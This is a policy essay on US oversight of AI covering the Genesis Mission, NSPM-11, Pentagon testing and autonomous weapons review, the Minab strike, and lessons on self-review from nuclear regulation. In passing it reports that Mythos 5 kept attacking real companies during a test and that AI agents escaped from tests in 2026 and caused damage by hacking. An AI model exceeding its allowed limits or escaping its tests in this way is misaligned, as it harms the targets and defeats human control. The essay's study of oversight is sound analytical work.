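The government had not finished its safety rules for biological research when the Mission began. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, starts its argument from an earlier executive order of May 2025, in which Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework for screening orders of synthetic genetic material. The office also had to replace a withdrawn policy on enhanced pathogens and dual-use research, which is research that could be used for harm,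 and to plan controls on such work outside federally funded laboratories. By December 2025, two agencies had banned funding for gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, but several of the promised rules were still unfinished.

The department was therefore preparing to speed up biology before the government had settled which biological work needed special oversight. Kratsios runs the science office that owed the new rules, so he was responsible both for leading the Mission and for completing some of the limits on it. Sokhansanj and Arnold are fairly hopeful and think the Mission could push the government to finish the rules. They are more worried about private scientists, who might combine a federal model with experiments in their own laboratories. Federal rules clearly cover government-funded research but may not cover those experiments.

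The department's reasons for relying on its own controls have to be pieced together from its documents. On its ModCon page, the department argues that the commercial market is unlikely to supply the transparency and assurance that its science requires, and it lists "independent scientific evaluation" among the things ModCon provides instead. In its slides, the consortium promises safeguards that "guarantee safety and security" throughout a model's life. In March 2026, experts from across the department were also working on a plan for cybersecurity and vetting users. The order leaves existing law in force, so a robotic laboratory has to follow the safety rules that already apply to it.

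Some of this is persuasive, because a fusion physicist can tell when a model's prediction makes no physical sense, which a specialist in language models often can't. But "independent" here seems to mean independent of the companies that sell AI, since the same passage promises "vendor-independent" agents. The evaluators still work in the department's laboratories on the department's programme. No developer of advanced AI can yet honestly give such a guarantee, and the consortium has not published results that would support it.

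The Department of Energy has asked more direct questions about safety in the past. Its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024), a public consultation on an earlier plan, asked what should guide the department's "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", especially for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The notice for the department's next consultation, *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), outlines questions about partnerships, data, self-improving models and cloud access, but mentions no safety tests. The department may have continued the tests anyway.

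### The first annual report and Congress

The first annual report was due by 24 November 2026, but no public copy seems to have appeared by early December. The department marked the date with its fact sheet, which covers some of the same topics as section 6, including research projects, computing and partnerships. In an interview four days earlier, Gil discussed the Mission's achievements and remaining work, and disputed reports that his office was diverting other research money to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

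Congress has funded parts of the Mission but does not appear to have passed a law to govern it. The House science committee held a hearing in December 2025 at which Gil was the only witness. When Wright appeared before the committee in June 2026, Democrats challenged him on many subjects, including Genesis (Zhang, 2026). The administration had asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office in the department, which would support the Mission. IFP reported in mid-2026 that the House seemed unwilling to provide the money and that the Senate had not decided. It advised Congress to demand clear goals and measurable results before providing more money. Congress could also make further funding conditional on safety results.

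The GENESIS Act (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would give the executive order the force of law. Representative Mike Kennedy of Utah introduced the bill in December 2025, and it was still in committee in May 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*GENESIS Act*). If Congress passed it, a later president could no longer cancel the annual report by signing another order. But the report would still cover the same six subjects, and the Secretary would still not have to include a safety assessment.

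## Military and intelligence AI: review inside the chain of command

The Department of Energy builds many of its own models, but the Department of War and the intelligence agencies mostly buy theirs, so the developer has usually finished training a frontier model before a military reviewer sees it. The reviewer can still judge whether the model is fit for a military task, what it may connect to, and how much soldiers and analysts should rely on it. Nearly everyone who makes those judgements answers to the Secretary of War or to the head of an intelligence agency.

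### How the Pentagon buys frontier models

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop prototypes, including AI agents, for national security work. Anthropic's Claude was the first commercial large language model permitted to run on classified networks, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

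Early in 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on how Claude could be used, and began to replace it. In May it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls this a historic step but doesn't give the value of the agreements or list the systems' uses.

The press has reported some uses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes models that sift large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets. Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, was reportedly using Claude Mythos in June despite the break with Anthropic.

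Once a company accepts the "any lawful use" terms that Hegseth ordered in January, only the department's own reviewers can forbid a use that is lawful but reckless.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The current rules are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. They apply to the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. The first two of the memorandum's four "pillars", adoption and adaptation, require agencies to give their staff the most advanced models "without delay" and to adapt commercial products where they can. The other two, assurance and accountability, relate to safety.

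The assurance standard requires every AI system that the agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and to operate within the law. Section 6 defines the four terms:

- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- Robustness is the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, including outside the intended ones.
- Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
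- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

A model that kept attacking real companies during a test, as Mythos 5 did, would have trouble meeting this standard. But the memorandum sets no pass mark for any of the four properties. All four concern whether a system does what its operators want, so a model that skilfully helped an operator design a pathogen could score well on all of them.

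The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This prevents a supplier from switching off a system in the middle of an operation, but it also removes a safeguard. A company that discovered a serious fault months late, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.6, would need official approval before it could withdraw or repair a model in military use. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract terms (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

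The details depend on documents that the memorandum orders other officials to write. Four of them matter most for safety.

| Document | Due in 2026 | Who writes it | Who reviews it before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised directive on autonomous weapons | 3 September | Secretary of War | Nobody named |
| Policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director, in coordination with Kratsios | Nobody named |
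| Strategy for risk management and assurance | 3 October | Secretary of War, Director of National Intelligence and NSA director | Kratsios, the budget director, the National Cyber Director and the national security adviser |
| Standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | 3 October | Secretary of War, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence | Kratsios and the National Cyber Director |

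Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the defence term for checking that a system works as required. The officials who write the testing methods also run the agencies that will use the systems. The NSA is well qualified for the work because it has its own AI Security Center and staff with the necessary clearances. But if it uses Mythos, its director is helping to set the tests for a product the agency wants to keep.

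White House officials receive the two October documents "for review". The memorandum does not explicitly give them power to approve or reject either one, although the President's advisers could presumably delay a document they disliked. The Commerce Department is not a recipient, and the memorandum gives its testing body, CAISI, no role. CAISI may still have influence through senior staff who were due to move to the White House and work for Kratsios and the National Cyber Director.

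The memorandum sets stricter rules for suppliers than for test results. Agencies must end their contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, but must personally report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days. Nobody has a similar duty to report a model that fails a test. Section 6 defines "AI incident response", a term that appears nowhere else in the public text, though the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

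Under the paragraph, "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" remain accountable for avoiding censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, and for respecting civil liberties. The paragraph doesn't mention accidents. An officer whose AI system malfunctioned and killed someone would answer for it under ordinary military law, as he would for any other equipment.

The department does not appear to have published a revised weapons directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It is unclear whether the agencies delivered the October documents. They have to publish the TEVV methods only "where appropriate", so they could have met that deadline without publishing them.

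### What the 2024 memorandum did differently

NSPM-11 replaced the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), usually called NSM-25, which President Biden signed that October. NSM-25 made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI, the government's main contact for AI developers. The institute was to lead voluntary pre-release tests of frontier models, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and autonomous behaviour. The Energy Department handled nuclear risks, and the NSA ran classified cyber tests. Every agency that tested a model for safety had to share the results with the institute within 30 days.

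This gave civilians a part in testing models the military might later buy, but it did not let them review military AI. Section 3.3 excluded any system the government was considering for its own national security use and left the evaluation to the agency that wanted it. The military's testing for its own uses was therefore already in-house. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, writes with Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right* that the new approach brings testing in-house, but for the military the change was losing a civilian partner whose findings it could have compared with its own.

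Biden's memorandum also required a public framework for agencies' use of AI. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, which brings together the second-ranking officials of several departments, had to approve it. The framework had to list forbidden uses and set minimum practices for "high impact" ones, including sufficient testing, human oversight and continuing monitoring. Agencies had to keep an annual inventory of those high-impact uses and protect whistleblowers, but they could waive some of the framework's requirements.

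Within days, the privacy group EPIC objected in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 had no such framework. The governance policy due in September could restore part of it, because the memorandum requires the policy to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate.

Specialists disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the Biden-era policies, sees more continuity than change. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that he saw no dramatic break and that the memorandum emphasised the right things about testing. Horowitz and Shanahan are right that the principles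 are much the same in both documents. But the earlier one also set out what an agency had to do before it relied on a high-impact system, and NSPM-11 left most of that to later documents.

### The Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's most independent internal reviewer is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the post in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent and must give Congress reasons for dismissing one. The director reports directly to the Secretary and sends an annual report to Congress. The office also has a legal right to see any department records it needs.

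These protections cover the director's job, which makes him hard to silence, but a Secretary can still leave him with too few people to run the tests. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 people to 46, saying much of its work was redundant. In its next budget request, the Pentagon asked for two-thirds less money for the office, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

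The office's procedures also suit missiles better than language models. Its legal duties apply mainly to weapons programmes above a cost threshold set by Congress. A $200 million contract for AI prototypes falls well below the usual threshold, though the director can add smaller programmes. The most important tests come before a weapon enters full production. Language models have no such stage, and a supplier may replace one within months.

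### The review of autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense has a separate procedure for weapons that can attack without a person choosing the target. Its *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced the original 2012 policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

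Besides the ordinary testing and legal review that most weapons go through, an autonomous weapon needs a review by senior Department of Defense officials before development and again before deployment, unless it is exempt. The exemptions in the 2023 version of the policy include some systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, and some that use non-lethal force against equipment, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Cyber weapons are also exempt, although the AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 did their damage by hacking. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out the cyber exemption before the 2023 revision, which kept it.

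Senior officials with clearances and real authority over the programme review the weapon in advance, but they belong to the department that wants it. Outsiders know little about how strict they are, because Pentagon officials repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the procedure. Experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision added a helpful flowchart and a working group but no major new limits. One thought it was partly meant to tell project managers they could go ahead. Congress has since required the department to report waivers (*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, Section 1061).

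The directive's main safeguard is that people must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The government has deliberately left the phrase undefined, arguing that the right level depends on the situation. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the written rule is less strict. CSIS had noted years earlier that this phrase never appears in the department's policy and that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons.

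How the military operates a weapon can matter as much as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an Anduril drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said an operator still made the final decision to attack. A commander could drop that step without changing the drone, so a reviewer who approved the Altius as semi-autonomous would need to hear about any change in procedure.

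The directive covers weapons, but much of the military's new AI is used for intelligence and planning. It is unclear how the Pentagon's categories would apply to an AI agent that proposes a plan of attack to a commander. The revision that Trump ordered could settle this. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short for a sweeping rewrite.

Hegseth has meanwhile moved quickly to field more autonomous weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone work together. A memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The two officials setting it up report directly to Hegseth, who also has to issue the revised safety directive.

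In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would make the review compulsory, so that a Secretary could not abolish it by rewriting a directive. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The test office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds would check that these systems work in realistic conditions. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

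### Whether commanders are the right reviewers

The argument for leaving review to commanders starts from democratic accountability. Voters elect the President, who commands the Secretary of War, who commands the officers using the system, but they don't elect Anthropic's executives or METR's researchers. If a panel of outside experts wrongly forbade a weapon in wartime, soldiers might die and voters could not remove the people responsible. Horowitz writes that the right approach to military AI is to keep humans responsible and accountable, and that experts from both parties have argued this for years.

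Commanders also know the mission and can weigh the danger of a faulty system against the danger of going without it. They have good reason to avoid weapons that fail, because their own troops suffer first. Horowitz told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. The incentive to prevent failures is strongest for faults that endanger American soldiers, weaker for faults that kill foreign civilians, and weaker still for a loss of control, which no commander has yet experienced.

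This kind of responsibility mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. A court-martial can punish an officer who ignored a warning, but someone must first find the fault and give the warning. Officers in the field can't tell by inspecting a model that it handles old satellite images badly, so they depend on testers. Those testers work for the same department, which its Secretary has told to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and a tester who asks for three more months is delaying the Secretary's policy. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen."

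Even after an unlawful attack, it may be hard to say who was responsible. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm searches the area for vehicles that seem to belong to the original group. If the resulting strike violates the laws of war, the commander who approved the attack may never have approved that target. Punishing the commander would be questionable, and nobody else in the chain of command chose the target either.

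Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to do more, but for different reasons. Nguyen mainly worries that the government depends on technology it did not design and cannot replicate. He supports what he calls an "assured intelligence model", with standard tests, a dedicated test range and independent evaluation. He wants Congress to pay for these and to write the limits on military AI and domestic surveillance into law, instead of leaving the executive to interpret "lawful" for itself. His plan would do a lot for competence but less for independence, because the agencies would build most of the testing system.

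Horowitz is more worried about the people in charge. He accepts the memorandum's principle but writes that it works only if those enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so. He would like a law that puts human decisions at the centre of any use of force. But a president who ignored the memorandum's checks might ignore that law too, at least until a court or Congress forced compliance.

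### The Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

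The Pentagon carried out the strike, operated the targeting software and then investigated itself. It opened an inquiry in March and interviewed service members who had taken part. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report, calls the inquiry independent, although it was internal, and describes a delay to a review of the intelligence behind the strike. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to Trump, reports that he had publicly blamed Iran long before the investigators finished. If so, their findings would contradict the president, who heads their chain of command.

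The best account of those findings comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited officials involved in the unreleased review who blamed faulty intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, the targeting system made by the software company Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. Outdated images could have misled human analysts as well. AI may have made the mistake more likely by producing targets faster than a smaller staff could check them.

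David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account of over-reliance on AI, because the person who made the decision could have relied too heavily on it. If Petraeus is right, a rule requiring human approval would probably not have saved the school. Directive 3000.09 would probably not have applied, since a system that recommends targets to people does not engage those targets itself.

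The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so AI's exact part in the strike remains unresolved. Claude reportedly helped with attacks on the first day of the war, but that does not show that it had any part in choosing the school. The Pentagon's inquiry may be the only one with the records needed to determine what part AI played.

Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them on 23 October, nearly eight months after the strike, according to EconoTimes. The chain of command is supposed to answer to voters, but they knew of the findings only through the press.

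## Independence: whether a government can check itself

The Pentagon investigated its own strike on Minab, and Energy Department laboratories evaluate the department's own models. Officials often call such reviewers independent, but the word can mean several things.

A reviewer's independence depends on how it is appointed and removed, how it is funded, and whom it reports to. It also depends on the reviewer's other duties, because a body that must promote a technology as well as check it has a reason to approve the work. A reviewer can have some of these protections and lack others. For example, the Pentagon's test director has a well-protected post, but the Secretary of War halved the director's staff.

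Independence also depends on whose project it is. The Commerce Department's testers do not answer to the Secretary of War, so they could review a Pentagon project with some detachment. But the Genesis Mission is the President's own programme, and every official in the executive branch ultimately answers to him.

### The argument against self-review

The case against letting a sponsor review its own project has three premises:

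1. The sponsor gains when the project makes progress.
2. A reviewer who answers to the sponsor comes to share that interest.
3. A reviewer who shares it applies a lower standard than an outsider would.

If all three are true, a project that reviews itself will sometimes go ahead when an outside reviewer would have stopped it. Test results for a frontier model are often ambiguous, and a reviewer could in good faith decide either way on whether a worrying one justifies a three-month delay.

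A sponsor also has an interest in safety, because it loses from an accident, sometimes everything. But it sees progress within months, while an accident may never happen, or may happen after the current officials have left. Nuclear power provides the best-documented example of how officials weigh progress against the risk of an accident.

### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to run a government monopoly on nuclear technology. A 1954 law let private companies build reactors and left the AEC with three jobs: making weapons, promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do all three. They were historians at the agency that later took over regulation, so they had some reason to approve of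 that change, but the AEC officials they quote make much of the same argument.

The commissioners were in a hurry to develop civilian reactors because they feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would get ahead. Commissioner Thomas Murray spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race", and two years later his colleague Willard Libby worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". Congress also pushed them. In 1956 two members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, introduced a bill to make the agency build six pilot plants, and the bill narrowly failed.

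In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers knew much less about this design than about the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) consulted its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time outside experts, which replied that there was too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC's own regulatory staff was more optimistic. The company had agreed to run tests to answer the experts' questions, and the staff recommended a construction permit.

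By then AEC chairman Lewis Strauss had told a congressional hearing, while his agency was still evaluating the application, that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The commissioners granted the permit on 2 August by three votes to one, on condition that the company settle the safety questions before receiving an operating licence. Commissioner Harold Vance explained that the commission would not normally issue a permit until it was satisfied about safety, but that waiting "might delay a very important program".

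Vance described both the usual standard and his reason for departing from it, which is unusually direct evidence that an interest in progress can lower the standard. The evidence that the staff were more lenient because they worked for the AEC is weaker, since they could point to the promised tests. Murray is a counterexample, because he had been as keen as anyone to win the nuclear race, yet he told Congress about the experts' doubts and cast the only vote against the permit. The reactor had a partial meltdown in 1966 that harmed nobody, so its record does not settle who was right.

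The AEC also tried to keep the disagreement private. It offered the Joint Committee a copy of the experts' report only if the committee kept it confidential, and it refused to give one to the governor of Michigan, where the reactor would be built.

The Joint Committee's staff then studied whether to give regulation to a separate agency. They advised against it, mainly because they thought an agency that only regulated would struggle to recruit qualified people. A separate AI reviewer might well have the same trouble. In 1957 Congress instead wrote the expert committee into law, made its reports on licence applications public and required public hearings on every reactor. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because they were attached to an insurance bill it badly wanted. It put its regulators under a separate director in 1961 and moved them to a different site in 1963, but the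 same commissioners remained in charge of both promotion and safety.

### What the split changed

Congress divided the AEC through the Energy Reorganization Act, which President Ford signed on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration both opened on 19 January 1975, and the research agency became part of the new Department of Energy in October 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

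Commercial reactors now had a regulator, the NRC, with no duty to promote them. A reactor at Three Mile Island still partly melted down in 1979, when the NRC was only four years old. The NRC's record since then has been good, and NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) credits it with keeping American reactors safe.

The Act separated promotion from regulation for private companies' nuclear work, but mostly left the two together for the government's own. The weapons programme and the national laboratories went to the research agency and then to the Department of Energy, which still runs them and is responsible for most of their safety. Those laboratories now build many of the Genesis Mission's models.

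### Whether one agency can regulate another

Even a separate reviewer may not be able to make another agency obey. *Can the government regulate itself?*, a 1977 National Affairs essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, examines cases in which one agency has to "modify the behavior of another". Wilson and Rachal thought this was harder than regulating a private company, and Koppell (1998) sets out their four reasons in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*.

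- A regulator usually can't cut off another agency's money. The government could threaten a private hospital's Medicare payments, but Congress funds veterans' hospitals separately.
- An agency can plead a competing public purpose. The Boston Housing Authority answered complaints about housing code violations by pointing to its duty to keep rents low.
- The regulator has no control over the other agency's budget, staff or structure.
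- The agency can find allies elsewhere in government, and Wilson and Rachal believed that the separation of powers kept courts from settling disputes between agencies.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of administrative and court battles over the environmental effects of its Tellico Dam, then won an exemption from Congress with the help of allies. Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

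Koppell objected that all of Wilson and Rachal's examples were public bodies. Private companies also resist regulators and lobby politicians, so without a comparison between the two, the essay might show only that regulation is difficult. He compared 16 published case studies, half about public organisations and half about private ones, and found few clear differences. Courts were active in half of the public cases and a quarter of the private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal would have expected. He called the results inconclusive, and 16 cases were too few to settle the question.

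### Evidence from power plants, hospitals and water utilities

In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2015) made the comparison on a much larger scale. They chose industries in which public and private owners run similar facilities under the same federal rules. For the Clean Air Act, they used 2000–2011 records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals. Governments owned 11% of the power plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used 2010–2013 records on 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89% of these utilities.

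They then estimated how much difference public ownership made between otherwise similar facilities, controlling for size, past violations, the income and population of the surrounding county, and differences between states and years.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of clean air rules in a year | About 9% more likely | Yes |
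| High-priority clean air violation | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction for a clean air violation | About 1% less likely | No |
| Fine for a clean air violation | About 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a water violation | 3% less likely | No |

Some of these percentages reflect small absolute differences. Public ownership raised the chance of either kind of clean air violation by only about one percentage point, and it added 0.02 health violations a year at a typical water utility. The gap in testing and reporting violations was larger, at 0.18 a year. Konisky and Teodoro consider testing and reporting violations the better guide to management, since a utility has more control over whether it takes samples on time than over how clean its river is.

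The clean air result was also less certain beyond power plants and hospitals. When the analysis included every large source of air pollution in the federal records, the difference was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant. Konisky warned against drawing simplistic conclusions from the study, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

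Their explanation is political. A public manager who needs money to comply has to persuade elected officials or voters to provide it, while a company can often pass the cost on to its customers. The regulator can't close the only waterworks in town, and if it fines a public utility, local taxpayers pay. It may also see the utility's managers as fellow public servants.

A secret AI project would resemble these facilities only in part. Most of them were local, and just 15 of the 346 public power plants belonged to the federal government. Regulators of water utilities also have numerical limits, standard tests and thousands of similar utilities to compare. The regulator of a classified frontier model would have none of these and might not recognise a violation. Managers of the project would be more tempted to save time, and money would probably matter less, because a project with the President's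 backing could pay for safety tests more easily than a small town can replace its pipes.

Other parts of the explanation apply more strongly to a national AI project. It would have powerful allies, and a regulator could hardly threaten to replace it with a competitor. The percentages in the table therefore can't predict how such a project would behave, though the effect would probably run in the same direction. The regulators in the study were federal and state environmental officials, separate from the utilities they policed, and they still fined public polluters less often. A reviewer inside the sponsoring agency might well be even more lenient, but Konisky and Teodoro did not test this.

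### The physicists who checked whether the air would burn

The best evidence on the other side comes from the Manhattan Project. Early on, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that could spread through the whole atmosphere. His colleague Arthur Compton called this "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take the chance.

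The project's own scientists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could start a fusion reaction that spread through the atmosphere. Each fusion would have to leave enough energy in the surrounding air to set off the next, so they compared the energy that the reactions would release with the energy that hot air would lose as radiation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their 1946 report's conclusion that the losses exceed the gains at any temperature, which means the reaction would die out. According to Discover's version of the article, the gains would have been a thousandth of the losses even at 11 billion kelvins, whereas a bomb briefly reaches only tens of millions.

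The physicists reported that the safety margin shrank as the temperature rose, and called this disquieting. They then showed that no bomb under consideration could heat the air that much.

These people worked in secret, under military command and in what they believed was a race with Germany. They still looked hard for a reason to stop, so sharing the sponsor's interest does not always lower a reviewer's standard. But their situation was unusual because a mistake would have killed them and their families along with everyone else, and no military advantage could make up for that. An AI developer who seriously expects a loss of control may feel the same way, but most other failures of a state AI project would harm strangers, as the Minab strike did. They could also use known physics to work out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, whereas no comparable calculation can yet show how a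 frontier model will behave in a new setting.

No outside body appears to have checked the Manhattan Project's calculation that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere before the first test in July 1945, and the formal report dates from August 1946. There is also no clear record of how much risk the project was willing to accept. Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets before the test on whether the bomb would destroy the world, though his colleagues thought he was joking. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, James Conant, one of the project's leaders, briefly thought that the atmosphere had caught fire. Because the calculation was reassuring, it remains unknown whether the project's leaders would have heeded a warning.

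In 1954 American weapons scientists got another calculation badly wrong. Their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would react, and the fallout reached inhabited islands. Outside physicists might have made the same mistake, but the programme's secrecy gave few of them the chance to catch it.

### The President's power to remove reviewers

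For most of the last century, when Congress wanted to protect a regulator from the President, it usually set up a commission whose members served fixed terms. The President could remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business competition and protects consumers.

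On 13 June 2025 a White House official dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the NRC's five commissioners, in a short email that gave no reason. The dismissal took effect immediately, with four years left in his term. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that organisations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". The Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that no president had fired an NRC commissioner before. Hanson was a Democrat, but Trump had first appointed him, in 2020, according to NOTUS.

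Three weeks before the White House fired a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Trump had ordered a "wholesale revision" of the agency's safety rules. *White House fires NRC commissioner* (Behr, 2025) connects the dismissal with the President's plans for new reactors, which he wanted partly to power AI. Outsiders can't measure how the dismissal affected the remaining commissioners, but they all knew they could now be fired for objecting.

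The legal question reached the Supreme Court through another dismissal. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC because her service did not fit his administration's priorities (NPR, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). A lower court found the firing unlawful, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

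The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's view that the President must be able to remove anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf, because the Constitution gives that power to him alone. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for example by writing binding rules, deciding cases or suing. The Court ruled only on the FTC, but the President can probably now remove members of dozens of similar commissions without cause. These very likely include the members of the NRC, which writes binding rules and licenses private companies.

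The same day, the Court made an exception for Federal Reserve governors, citing the central bank's distinct history. It did not decide whether the President can directly remove lower-ranking officers whom agency heads appoint, a group that might include the head of a testing office. Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, expected the unanswered questions to cause chaos in the lower courts.

Under the ruling, the more power an AI review commission has to license or forbid work, the more clearly it exercises executive power, and the more easily the President can dismiss its members. A purely advisory panel has a better claim to protection from dismissal, though the Court did not guarantee it any. The Court's definition of executive power does not directly address a body that reviews only government projects, and so gives orders to agencies instead of private parties. But ordering a federal agency to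 stop work looks much like executive power, and a President would surely argue that it is.

Congress could put the reviewer in its own branch instead. The Supreme Court majority, quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*, accepts that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions". Such a body could investigate and report to Congress but could not carry out the law for the President. Congress can still give a reviewer inside the executive branch some independence.

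| Part of independence | What Congress can do | What the President can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Require the Senate's approval | Choose the nominee or leave the post empty |
| Removal | Probably little, if the reviewer exercises executive power | Dismiss the reviewer at will, as Trump has also done with inspectors general |
| Budget | Give the reviewer its own line of funding | Propose cuts and veto spending bills |
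| Reporting line | Require reports directly to Congress | Dismiss a reviewer over an unwelcome report |
| Duty to promote | Leave it out of the reviewer's legal duties | Press for speed by executive order |

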